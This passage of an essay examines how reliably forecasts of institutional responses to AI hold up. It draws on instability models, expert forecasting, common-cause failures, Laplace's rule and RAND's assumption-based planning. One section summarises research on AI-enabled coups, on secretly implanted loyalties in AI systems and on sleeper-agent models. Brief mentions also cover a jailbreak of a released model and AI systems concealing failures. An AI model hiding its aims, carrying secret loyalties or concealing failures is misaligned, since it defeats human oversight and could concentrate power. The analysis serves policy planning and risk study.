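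In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) checked the model's later performance. Between 2005 and 2014, only 35.3 percent of outbreaks occurred in the fifth of countries it ranked riskiest. A random fifth would have included about 20 percent. So few outbreaks occur in a decade that one country can move the figure by several points, but a fall of 50 points is hard to explain by chance.

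Because the riskiest fifth is an arbitrary cut-off, Bowlsby and colleagues used a measure that needs no cut-off, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen country that became unstable a higher risk score than a randomly chosen country that did not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose two countries that became unstable had risk scores of 9 and 4, and four that stayed stable had scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1. There are eight ways to pair an unstable country with a stable one. The unstable country has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

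On this scale, the model's score was about 0.83 for 1995 to 2004 and 0.58 for 2005 to 2014. These are rough estimates based on the figures for the riskiest fifth, counting two countries on the same side of the cut-off as a tie worth half a point. The full ranking would give somewhat different scores.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings did not fully account for the decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause, because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. The researchers also found similar problems in two other models. Erica Chenoweth, one of the four researchers, had helped to build one of these, which forecasts nonviolent uprisings. Håvard Hegre and others had built the other, which forecasts armed conflict. In 2013 they used it to predict that the share of countries with an internal armed conflict would fall by about half by 2050,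 but the number of conflicts has risen since then.

### Why the model got worse

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a model built in 2003 could not have stayed accurate, however carefully it was built.

Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, suspect that many earlier models were overfitted, meaning they were tuned so closely to their data that they picked up accidents as well as lasting patterns. They used forecasts for years before 2000 to build a simpler model with three variables (type of government, infant mortality and years since the last instability), then tested it on 2000 to 2015.

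The scale used to score the model penalises false alarms more heavily than AUROC does. Random guessing would score about 0.02, because outbreaks occur in about 2 percent of cases. The model's score for forecasts one year ahead fell from 0.108 to 0.078. Baillie and colleagues count this as a success because 0.078 is within the earlier score's margin of error. But that margin runs from 0.04 to 0.18, so the score could have fallen by more than half and still counted as a success.

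Another of their results fits the idea that the causes of instability change over time. They found no clear benefit from training the model on more than about 17 years of history. If the causes had stayed the same, older data should have kept helping, at least a little. They also found that, among countries with the same type of government and level of infant mortality, the estimated risk rises with the number of years a country has been stable. This is a reason not to treat a long quiet period as reassurance, though they don't claim that stability causes instability.

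Some decline was likely even if the world had not changed. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model performed best in the same decade that Goldstone and colleagues used to test it, and that test helped make the model famous. Models that attract attention for an unusually good result tend to do worse afterwards, just as a student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next. Three well-known models are therefore a biased sample too, though these were chosen for success instead of failure. They show that a good forecasting record can fade within ten years, but not what share of all forecasts will become less accurate.

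### The rule about rich democracies

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found a pattern that looked much firmer in data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They measured income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. A democracy with income per person below $1,000 had a 12.5 percent chance of collapsing each year, and the risk fell steadily as income rose. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, and *Modernization* called democracy in rich countries "impregnable".

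Observing 736 country-years without a collapse doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the true risk were 0.4 percent per country per year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collapse in that sample. Across 50 rich democracies, that risk would mean about one collapse every five years. The evidence is also weaker than 736 independent trials would be, because the same 32 countries appear year after year, and most of them were American allies during the Cold War.

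The rule had passed a serious test, because rich democracies went through a combined 252 years of economic decline and none fell, although such crises often destroyed poor democracies. The kind of threat varied much less than economic conditions did. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) points out that military coups were the main danger in the late twentieth century, and that elected leaders who gather power are now a greater one.

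Przeworski and Limongi's tentative explanation depends on this difference. They suggested that political groups choose between accepting election results and fighting to set up a dictatorship. In a rich country, people already live well, so they gain less from winning everything, and the wealth destroyed by fighting takes longer to rebuild. An elected leader who takes over the courts and television stations doesn't need to fight, so the threat of destroyed wealth may not protect rich democracies from this kind of takeover.

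The rule held for about 25 years after their data ended. In *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (Good Authority, 2016), the political scientist Jason Brownlee identified Turkey as a possible first exception. By 2010 its income per person was over a quarter higher than Argentina's in 1975. Brownlee thought it too early to be sure, but Freedom House downgraded Turkey to "not free" in 2018, and the authorities jailed President Erdoğan's strongest rival in March 2025.

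Hungary, which is richer still, may be a second exception to the rule, depending on how democracy is defined. Freedom House stopped calling it a democracy in 2020. But Przeworski and Limongi classed a country as a democracy if the opposition could win power in an election, and Hungary's opposition did so in 2026.

The United States still fits the rule, but less clearly than before. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) does not class the country as a liberal democracy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem still considers it an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, and the opposition won Congress in November. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* cites a model that put the chance of American democracy sinking to Hungary's level in 2015 at less than 1 in 3,000. That estimate may have been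 right for 2015, but models based on poverty and a recent transition to democracy would have missed any danger from other causes. This matters for AI scenarios because most of them depend on the American government more than on any other.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested people instead of models. Over almost 20 years, he asked experts what would happen in politics and economics, such as whether apartheid in South Africa would end peacefully. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the usual method. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

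Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. An article quoted by the blogger ayjay (2010) gives 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. The second prediction count is almost three times the first, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than random guessing. Those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better, and some of them narrowly beat the simple rule. Formal statistical models did best. Gardner and Tetlock add that even sophisticated models tend to work well until they suddenly fail, as the instability model did after 2004.

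The simple rule of predicting no change would have missed the upheavals of 1989 and 2011 and still beaten the average expert overall, because most things stay the same most of the time. Given Tetlock's result, anyone who responds to a few famous surprises by predicting upheaval everywhere will probably do worse than someone who never predicts it.

In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts' serious overconfidence was the most important finding. Later tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies suggested that people with a talent for forecasting can be found and trained. Overconfidence survives partly because experts can explain their failures away. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two common defences: the predicted event almost happened, or it will still happen and only the timing was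 wrong. Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007) adds a third, that the forecast was "the right mistake to make under the circumstances".

Any of these defences can be true. An event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten, and a forecaster can be early without being wrong about the cause. But forecasters can use these defences whether their theory is good or bad. Someone who says "I was early" and gives a new date has at least made another forecast that can fail. Vague wording prevents even this. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 percent chance, so no outcome can refute the claim that a government might step in after a serious AI incident.

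### Few scored forecasts of AI policy

AI policy seems to have no comparable record of scored forecasts. The published scorecards mostly cover technical progress, and the main political predictions in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are not yet due.

Two expectations about the US government have been informally tested. In 2023 the expectation was that it would keep taking AI risk seriously, and in 2025 that it would leave the most advanced models alone. Both assumed that existing policy would continue, and both proved wrong in less than two years. Tetlock's rule of predicting more of the same would have done badly on both.

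Two cases can't establish how often that rule fails in AI policy, and even ten would be weak evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave ten independent events an 80 percent chance each, six or fewer would happen about 12 percent of the time. Real policy forecasts also tend to succeed or fail together, because one election or one president's change of mind can settle many of them at once.

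### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a reliable relationship can disappear when a government tries to use it. People form habits and expectations under one policy and adapt when it changes, so the old relationship may no longer hold. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, and their standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment.

Suppose unemployment follows this rule:

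unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years people expect inflation of 2 percent. When inflation turns out to be 4 percent, companies mistake some of the rise in prices for higher demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls from 6 to 5 percent. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find a neat line:

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

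This line fits every year in the data. It implies that permanent inflation of 8 percent would cut unemployment to 3 percent. But once the government adopts that policy, people come to expect 8 percent. Actual inflation no longer exceeds expected inflation, so unemployment returns to 6 percent while inflation stays at 8 percent. More data from the old period would only have made the economist more confident in the line.

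The same thing could happen to evidence about AI companies. In 2026 companies voluntarily gave the American government early access to their models, under an order that gave officials no power to block releases. If officials began to use early access to stop releases, a company would have a reason to share less or to keep its best models for internal use. A study of cooperation under the 2026 order would therefore overestimate how much companies would cooperate under the stricter policy.

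Incident reports have a similar weakness. Companies have disclosed several alarming incidents themselves, and California sued OpenAI four months after one of them. Companies that expect lawsuits may investigate less thoroughly or write vaguer reports. A law requiring disclosure could counteract this, but only if outsiders can discover what a company left out.

Some regularities can survive a change in policy, so applying the critique means asking what people want and whether the new policy would change the best way for them to get it. AI companies will probably keep wanting more computing power under almost any policy, so a forecast that depends on that desire is fairly safe. People also need time to adapt, so an emergency order that surprises a company may work once even if it would fail as a permanent rule.

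### Continuity and response

Most of the theories that failed predicted that communist rule, Arab autocracy, or democracy in a rich country would last. Scenarios in which AI goes well usually require someone to do something new, such as order a halt or agree to inspections. The failures of the older theories are therefore not a direct reason to expect inaction on AI.

The two kinds of prediction are more alike than this suggests. American analysts in 1988 expected the Berlin Wall to stay because they thought Moscow would send troops if it had to. Bellin expected Arab rulers to survive because their soldiers would shoot. In both cases, continuity depended on an expected response that did not come. But Soviet leaders had sent troops several times before, whereas no government has ever stopped several companies from training more powerful AI.

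Sudden change can also produce action that looked impossible. In May 2026 a forecaster could have cited more than a year of evidence that the Trump administration would not interfere with the release of AI models. By the end of June the administration was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Within nine hours on 12 September, the heads of four competing AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Their endorsements look a little like the crowds in Kuran's theory, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to speak. Outsiders can't tell whether the later executives had privately agreed all along or only saw an advantage in joining.

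The prediction that governments will not act in time is therefore as vulnerable to sudden change as any other prediction of continuity. But sudden change can bring the wrong action, or the right action for only a few months, so it offers less support for a plan that needs a particular measure to stay in force.

### A much shorter record

The theories that failed had decades of evidence behind them, while assumptions about AI have a few years at most, which can establish much less. A record of 736 years without a collapse was compatible with an annual risk of about 0.4 percent. Three good responses to three AI incidents would be compatible with governments failing 63 percent of the time, because even at that failure rate there would be a 5 percent chance of three successes in a row.

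A short record should make people less complacent than a long one would, but in practice they often fill the gap with analogies, such as arms control treaties or the repair of the year 2000 bug. Those records are longer, but their lessons depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the year 2000 bug had a known deadline.

Statistical evidence also works best when there are many similar cases. Goldstone and colleagues could be right about a group of 251 without being able to say which 18 would have an outbreak. An AI scenario may depend on one president or the votes of ten committee members, and an average over many countries is little help in predicting what they will do. But researchers can study a handful of named people closely and know when their terms end, which nobody could do for the thresholds of millions of East Germans.

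All the governments in these data depended on large numbers of people to carry out orders, and several fell when soldiers or police refused. This limit could matter less as AI improves, because a government that gave that work to AI systems might no longer face it. Its survival would then depend on who, if anyone, controlled the systems. The historical record can't show how durable such a government would be, because there has never been one.

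### When the people in the forecast read it

Gardner and Tetlock point out that people try to predict one another and keep adapting to one another's predictions. This happens in all politics, but it is especially likely in AI because the field is small and the people a scenario describes may read it. Few of the soldiers in Tahrir Square had probably read Bellin, but JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*.

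A forecast that influential people read can help make itself true or false. Suppose two companies are in an assurance game, where each will slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, and both trust the same forecaster. If the forecaster announces a 60 percent chance that each company will slow down, both race, but at 70 percent both slow down. The companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so neither outcome proves that the forecaster understood them better beforehand.

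AI forecasts are harder to score because they can affect the outcomes they predict. A warning that prompts a government to act will look like a false alarm, as Schubert argued. A confident prediction of a race may help start one. But this doesn't excuse every failed forecast. Someone who claims that a warning prevented the predicted outcome should be able to name who changed course because of it.

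### What carries over to AI

Evidence about institutions goes out of date, and this is the finding that carries over most easily to AI. In its first decade, the instability model predicted 66 percentage points more of the outbreaks than random choice would have. In its second, that advantage fell by about three-quarters, to 15 points. There is no reason to expect patterns in AI policy to break down at the same rate, but American policy has already reversed twice in about 18 months. A study of how the US government treated AI companies in 2023 is useful history, but it is weak evidence about 2027 unless it identifies a cause that is still operating.

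The range of conditions a record covers is also more informative than its length. Rich democracies had survived 252 years of economic decline, which was good evidence that the next recession would not destroy one, but they had much less experience of elected leaders who set out to weaken the courts. Similarly, a hundred minor AI incidents that companies handled well would be little evidence of how a company would act if the safe response meant losing its lead. A single case in which a company gave up its lead to respond safely would be stronger evidence.

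The last lesson applies to critics of AI scenarios as much as to their authors. It is fairly easy to show that a plan depends on a fragile assumption, but that doesn't mean the plan will fail. In the instability model's best decade, countries in the riskiest fifth were about 24 times as likely as the others to have an outbreak of instability, yet about 93 percent of them stayed stable in any given year.

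## The odds that several safeguards fail at once

A plan that relies on one fragile assumption may still work, but a plan with several safeguards looks safer. If the government does nothing, AI companies might slow down together. If they don't, customers, investors and courts might still punish the company with the most dangerous product. All three safeguards would have to fail to leave no protection, but that is less reassuring if they could fail for the same reason.

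Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three safeguards fails 30 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 2.7 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now add a *common cause*, meaning one event or condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Say there is a 20 percent chance of a political shift after which each safeguard fails 90 percent of the time. Without the shift, each fails 15 percent of the time. Each safeguard still fails 30 percent of the time overall (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15), so someone who studied them one at a time would notice no difference. But all three now fail in about 14.9 percent of cases:

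0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ = 0.1458 + 0.0027 = 0.1485

That is more than five times as often, and the shift is present in 98 percent of those cases.

One safeguard's failure is now also evidence that the others will fail. In 18 percent of all cases, the shift occurs and a given safeguard fails, and in another 12 percent the safeguard fails without the shift. Seeing it fail therefore raises the estimated chance of the shift from 20 to 60 percent (18 out of 30), and the chance that any other safeguard fails from 30 to 60 percent. After two failures, the chance of the shift is 90 percent, and the chance that the last safeguard fails is 82.5 percent.

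These figures apply when the observer doesn't know why the first safeguard failed. The other safeguards are probably about as reliable as before if a safety bill dies because Congress ran out of time, but probably less reliable if the president vetoes it to beat China.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure only from 14.9 to 13.2 percent. One that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 7.4 percent. In a more extreme example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and in 10 percent of cases if they are perfectly correlated. The paper covers technical methods for making AI safe, but the first shared weakness it lists, that developers may be unwilling to spend money or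 give up performance for safety, is partly institutional.

Nuclear engineers have long had this problem, because reactors depend on backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) reviews failures from 1980 to 1995. In one case, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency diesel generators at the same time for a chemical test. The commission counted 131 common-cause events in such generators, some of them partial, and 1,346 independent failures. It could count them because many reactors use similar parts. Nobody has comparable data on AI regulators and AI companies, so the 20 percent chance of a political shift has to be a guess.

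### What 40 quiet years are worth

People who lack such data often rely on how long an institution has lasted. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this. If an event has happened *S* times in *T* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). After 40 years without a break, the rule gives a 1/42 chance, or 2.4 percent, of a break next year.

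To look ten years ahead, one applies the rule repeatedly, adding each further quiet year to the record:

chance of no break = 41/42 × 42/43 × … × 50/51 = 41/51

This leaves a 19.6 percent chance of at least one break. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on the unit of time. Counting four quiet decades instead of 40 quiet years gives 1/6, or 16.7 percent. Their corrected formula, which doesn't depend on the unit, gives the chance of no break in the next *t* years after *T* quiet years as 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). After 40 quiet years, the chance of a break within ten years is therefore exactly 20 percent.

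Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every possible failure rate is equally likely. With yearly trials, this implies a 50 percent chance of a break in the first year, which is far too high for most constitutions. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version also gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before a break.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. This is doubtful for institutions, since the risk to Eastern Europe's communist governments was much higher under Gorbachev than under his predecessors. The rule also gives a year in which nobody challenged an institution the same weight as a year in which it survived a crisis. The true risk could therefore be well above or below 20 percent. The figure is mainly useful as a reason to doubt that 40 quiet years make another ten almost certain.

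Arrangements for AI are much younger. The American scheme for voluntary testing before release began in June 2026. If we count it as unbroken for six months, the corrected formula gives a 50 percent chance of a break in the next six months and an 80 percent chance in the next two years. Those numbers come almost entirely from the starting assumption, because six months is hardly any evidence.

Combining long records can also make a joint failure look too unlikely when the safeguards depend on the same condition. Suppose three safeguards have each lasted 40 years, and each is given a 20 percent chance of breaking within the next ten. If one condition has kept all three working, their records amount to a single record, and the chance that all three break in that time could be close to 20 percent. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is correct only if the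 safeguards fail independently. Hungary's Constitutional Court, broadcasting regulator and electoral law looked like separate checks on the government, but two-thirds of parliament could change all of them, and in 2010 one party won that many seats.

### Rivalry with China

National rivalry is the best-documented common cause that could make several AI safeguards fail at once. On 13 September 2026, the day after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but did not want to lose the country's edge.

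The same concern limits what companies can agree on, since Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. It affects markets less directly. A government in a hurry might buy models that cautious customers refuse, or protect developers from lawsuits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government might even punish a company for setting limits. But there is less evidence for these market effects than for the effects on regulation and cooperation.

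Rivalry has not stopped every safety measure. Johnson also called for a meeting with industry leaders that weekend, and by the end of the month Trump had signed the voluntary accord with six companies. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that in November the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. If the restrictions preserve the American lead, they also leave time for a slowdown.

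Days later, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may have been sincere, or he may have wanted to slow a competitor that was ahead. An American offer of an agreement with real inspections would test his sincerity better than another speech would.

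### Dependence on AI investment

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent. Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

Fear of a crash could weaken regulation, company cooperation and market discipline at the same time. A president who takes credit for growth has a reason to avoid anything that might end it. AI companies need investors' money for data centres, and some of those investors lose money when development slows, as SoftBank's shareholders did on 14 September.

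Economists disagree about how much the economy depends on AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to U.S. growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). Baker thinks AI drove most of the growth in both investment and consumption, which leaves the economy vulnerable if the boom collapses (*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026).

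Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reaches a much lower figure. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the new data centres, and found that they had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices brought the total to 0.6 percent. Slok's figure is a contribution to growth, whereas Furman's compares the actual economy with one without the boom, in which interest rates would have been lower and housing investment stronger.

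If Furman is right, the country could give up some data-centre construction at little cost, though a fall in share prices would do more damage. But politicians may respond to the published growth figure, which doesn't show what growth would have been without the construction. This common cause is less certain than rivalry. Voters disliked data centres, and by September many politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from the projects as a result. Trump's pride in the growth figures shows only that he has a motive to protect growth. The evidence would be stronger if he had abandoned a safety measure for that reason.

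### A few people in control of the state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a common cause that could disable every safeguard. Advanced AI could let rulers do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A small group that controlled enough of this AI could seize the state, gaining control of the regulators and courts and the power to give companies orders.

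Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI makes this easier:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be loyal to one leader. An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- An AI company's chief executive could have AI workers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass it on, until it reached the ones that the army buys.
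- A few executives or officials could keep for themselves the systems that are best at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. No one has carried one out, so the evidence is different in kind from the evidence for rivalry. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them, so secret loyalties are technically possible. But the argument depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and most of it also requires governments or armies to hand over important work to AI. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but replacing soldiers and officials has much further to go.

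Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent experts check systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also advise against merging AI development into one project unless reducing other risks requires it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a merger, which leaves a few people able to take control of everyone else.

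AI could also make governments too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of private groups whose AI makes them too powerful to govern, as well as states that use AI to watch and control everyone. If governments became that weak, regulation would fail, and courts could not make a powerful company pay damages.

The three common causes may be connected. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme scenario in which rivalry and a desperate need for growth lead politicians to give AI companies their own, looser rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy, become part of the security state and use their wealth to gain political power. If that is plausible, rivalry and economic dependence are also early steps towards a seizure of power.

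### Failures that spread and failures that prompt action

Safeguards can also fail together when one failure causes another. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it partly blamed the government, citing "an anti-regulatory political climate" (Anthropic, 2026). It also cited unclear test results and safety requirements that a single company could hardly meet. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulatory input.

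By the end of July this view was common among American AI leaders, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It makes sense in an assurance game, because a law binding every company would give each one confidence that its rivals would cooperate. But a company that simply wanted to drop a burdensome promise would also have a reason to blame the government, so Anthropic's explanation is only moderate evidence.

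In other cases, the weakness of one safeguard has triggered another. California and New York passed AI safety laws while Congress passed none. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that those laws and the EU's rules built on companies' voluntary safety policies. After OpenAI's precautions failed in July, the company stopped some training and California sued. Similarly, most common-cause problems in nuclear plants come to light when a test finds a fault in one part and staff then check its backup.

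Suppose each failure alerts the remaining safeguards, so that another fails only 20 percent of the time after one failure, and the last fails only 10 percent after two. Each safeguard still fails 30 percent of the time overall in every row of this table.

| How the failures are related | Another fails after one has | The last fails after two have | All three fail | None fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
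| Independent | 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 34% |
| A political shift affects them all | 60% | 82.5% | 14.9% | 49% |
| Each failure alerts the others | 20% | 10% | 0.6% | 27% |

The events of 2026 include examples of both kinds of connection. The helpful responses mostly followed failures that were public, did limited damage and left months to react, so they are weak evidence about failures that an AI system conceals or that are caused by the people who would normally respond. For those kinds of failure, the second row is a better guide than the third.

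### The multiple-stage fallacy

Wrongly assuming independence can also make an outcome look too unlikely. If a government's response to a warning has five links, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 33 percent. But if someone estimated 80 percent for each link separately, without assuming that the earlier ones had held, the true chance could be much higher than 33 percent.

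Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the government is capable, in which case each link holds 95 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance that it is weak, in which case each link holds 35 percent of the time. Each link still holds 80 percent of the time overall, but all five now hold in 58 percent of cases (0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵). A government that has managed the first four links is almost certainly capable, so its chance of managing the fifth is about 95 percent.

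In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets then put his chance of winning the nomination at 74 percent, and he went on to win it.

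Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such forecasts. People forget to update on the success of earlier stages, or don't update far enough. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. The five links are open to the second error, because the Trump administration got OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 even though it had no legal authority to require this.

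Some readers objected to calling this a fallacy, because multiplying the probabilities gives the right result if each one is correct. One of them, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. The objection is fair, and the remedy is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Sometimes this lowers the combined probability. For example, if an investigation takes months to establish whose system caused the harm, less time remains to act, so success at one step can make failure at a later one more likely.

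Whether correlation helps or hurts depends on how many parts of a plan have to work. A government responds well only if all five links hold, so correlation between them helps. It hurts in the case of the three safeguards, because any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. In the table, the political shift makes it more likely that all three safeguards fail, but it also raises the chance that none fails from 34 to 49 percent. A plan that needed a new law, a joint slowdown and cautious investors would therefore be more likely to succeed if the three shared a common cause than if they were independent.

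## Planning with an institutional assumption that may fail

People have to plan for AI before they know how governments will respond, and nobody can say with confidence how likely each response is. American military planners had a similar problem when the Soviet bloc collapsed, because their usual method extended current trends into one most likely future. RAND, a research organisation, had been developing an alternative for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how it works.

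### Assumption-based planning

The method starts from a plan that already exists and has five steps.

1. List the plan's assumptions, meaning everything it takes for granted about the future.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are observable events that would show the assumption is failing or holding.
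4. Choose *shaping actions*, steps to take now that make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, steps to take now that limit the damage if it fails.

Shaping and hedging actions are easy to confuse. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of someone with an unreliable car who has planned a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour beforehand to lend another car is a hedging action, because it saves the dinner if the first car breaks down anyway.

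Assumptions that nobody has written down are the hardest to find. RAND's researchers found one in a draft of Army doctrine, which relied on American long-range weapons staying effective and didn't discuss what to do if they failed. To find events that could break such assumptions, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter.

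Dewar also recommends showing the list to people who did not write the plan. A reader did something similar in a comment on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China. The reader thought the plan assumed that by 2028 American leaders would see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem, and that it overlooked the possibility that the government would take over the AI companies. Similarly, *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work.

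### Restricting a dangerous model before release

A plan that assumes the US government will restrict a dangerous model before its release depends on at least five smaller assumptions, all of which must hold.

| What has to be true | What happens if it is false | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shows officials the model first | Officials learn of the danger when everybody else does | Companies have given early access, but the scheme is voluntary |
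| Testers recognise the danger in time | Officials let the model through | They get up to 30 days, and the testing framework is secret |
| Officials can stop the release | The company may ignore them | OpenAI agreed to stagger GPT-5.6, but no law required it to |
| The president wants to stop it | Nobody uses the power | Trump's position changed several times in the autumn |
| The danger begins with the release | The restriction comes too late | The prototype behind most of the July break-in was never meant for release |

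Events in June 2026 tested several of these assumptions. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model for general use on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. The order included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not "provide specific details of its national security concern".

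Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

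The government had evidently found a legal power it could use within days, which is good evidence against the assumption that it will never interfere with a model. But officials acted after the release, and the order distinguished people by nationality, even though an American could misuse the same weakness. OpenAI's staggered launch of GPT-5.6 later that month is better evidence for a restriction before release, but OpenAI could have refused.

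The last two assumptions in the table seem most likely to fail. A president can change position within weeks, and the July break-in had already shown that a model can do harm before its release.

### Signposts with dates

Political signposts are harder to choose than technical ones. When Dewar and colleagues ran a workshop on the Army's future, participants could easily name signs that an enemy was learning to defeat American weapons, because countries demonstrate new technology years before they field it. They had much more trouble naming signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. The UN had just sent troops to Croatia, but one mission was not enough to show that it was taking over that role.

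It therefore helps to choose several signposts and decide in advance how to read each one. The first three dates below come from the September accord between Trump and six companies and from the charter of the Super Intelligence Force. The last two are examples of deadlines a planner might set.

| Date | The assumption is holding if | The assumption is failing if |
|---|---|---|
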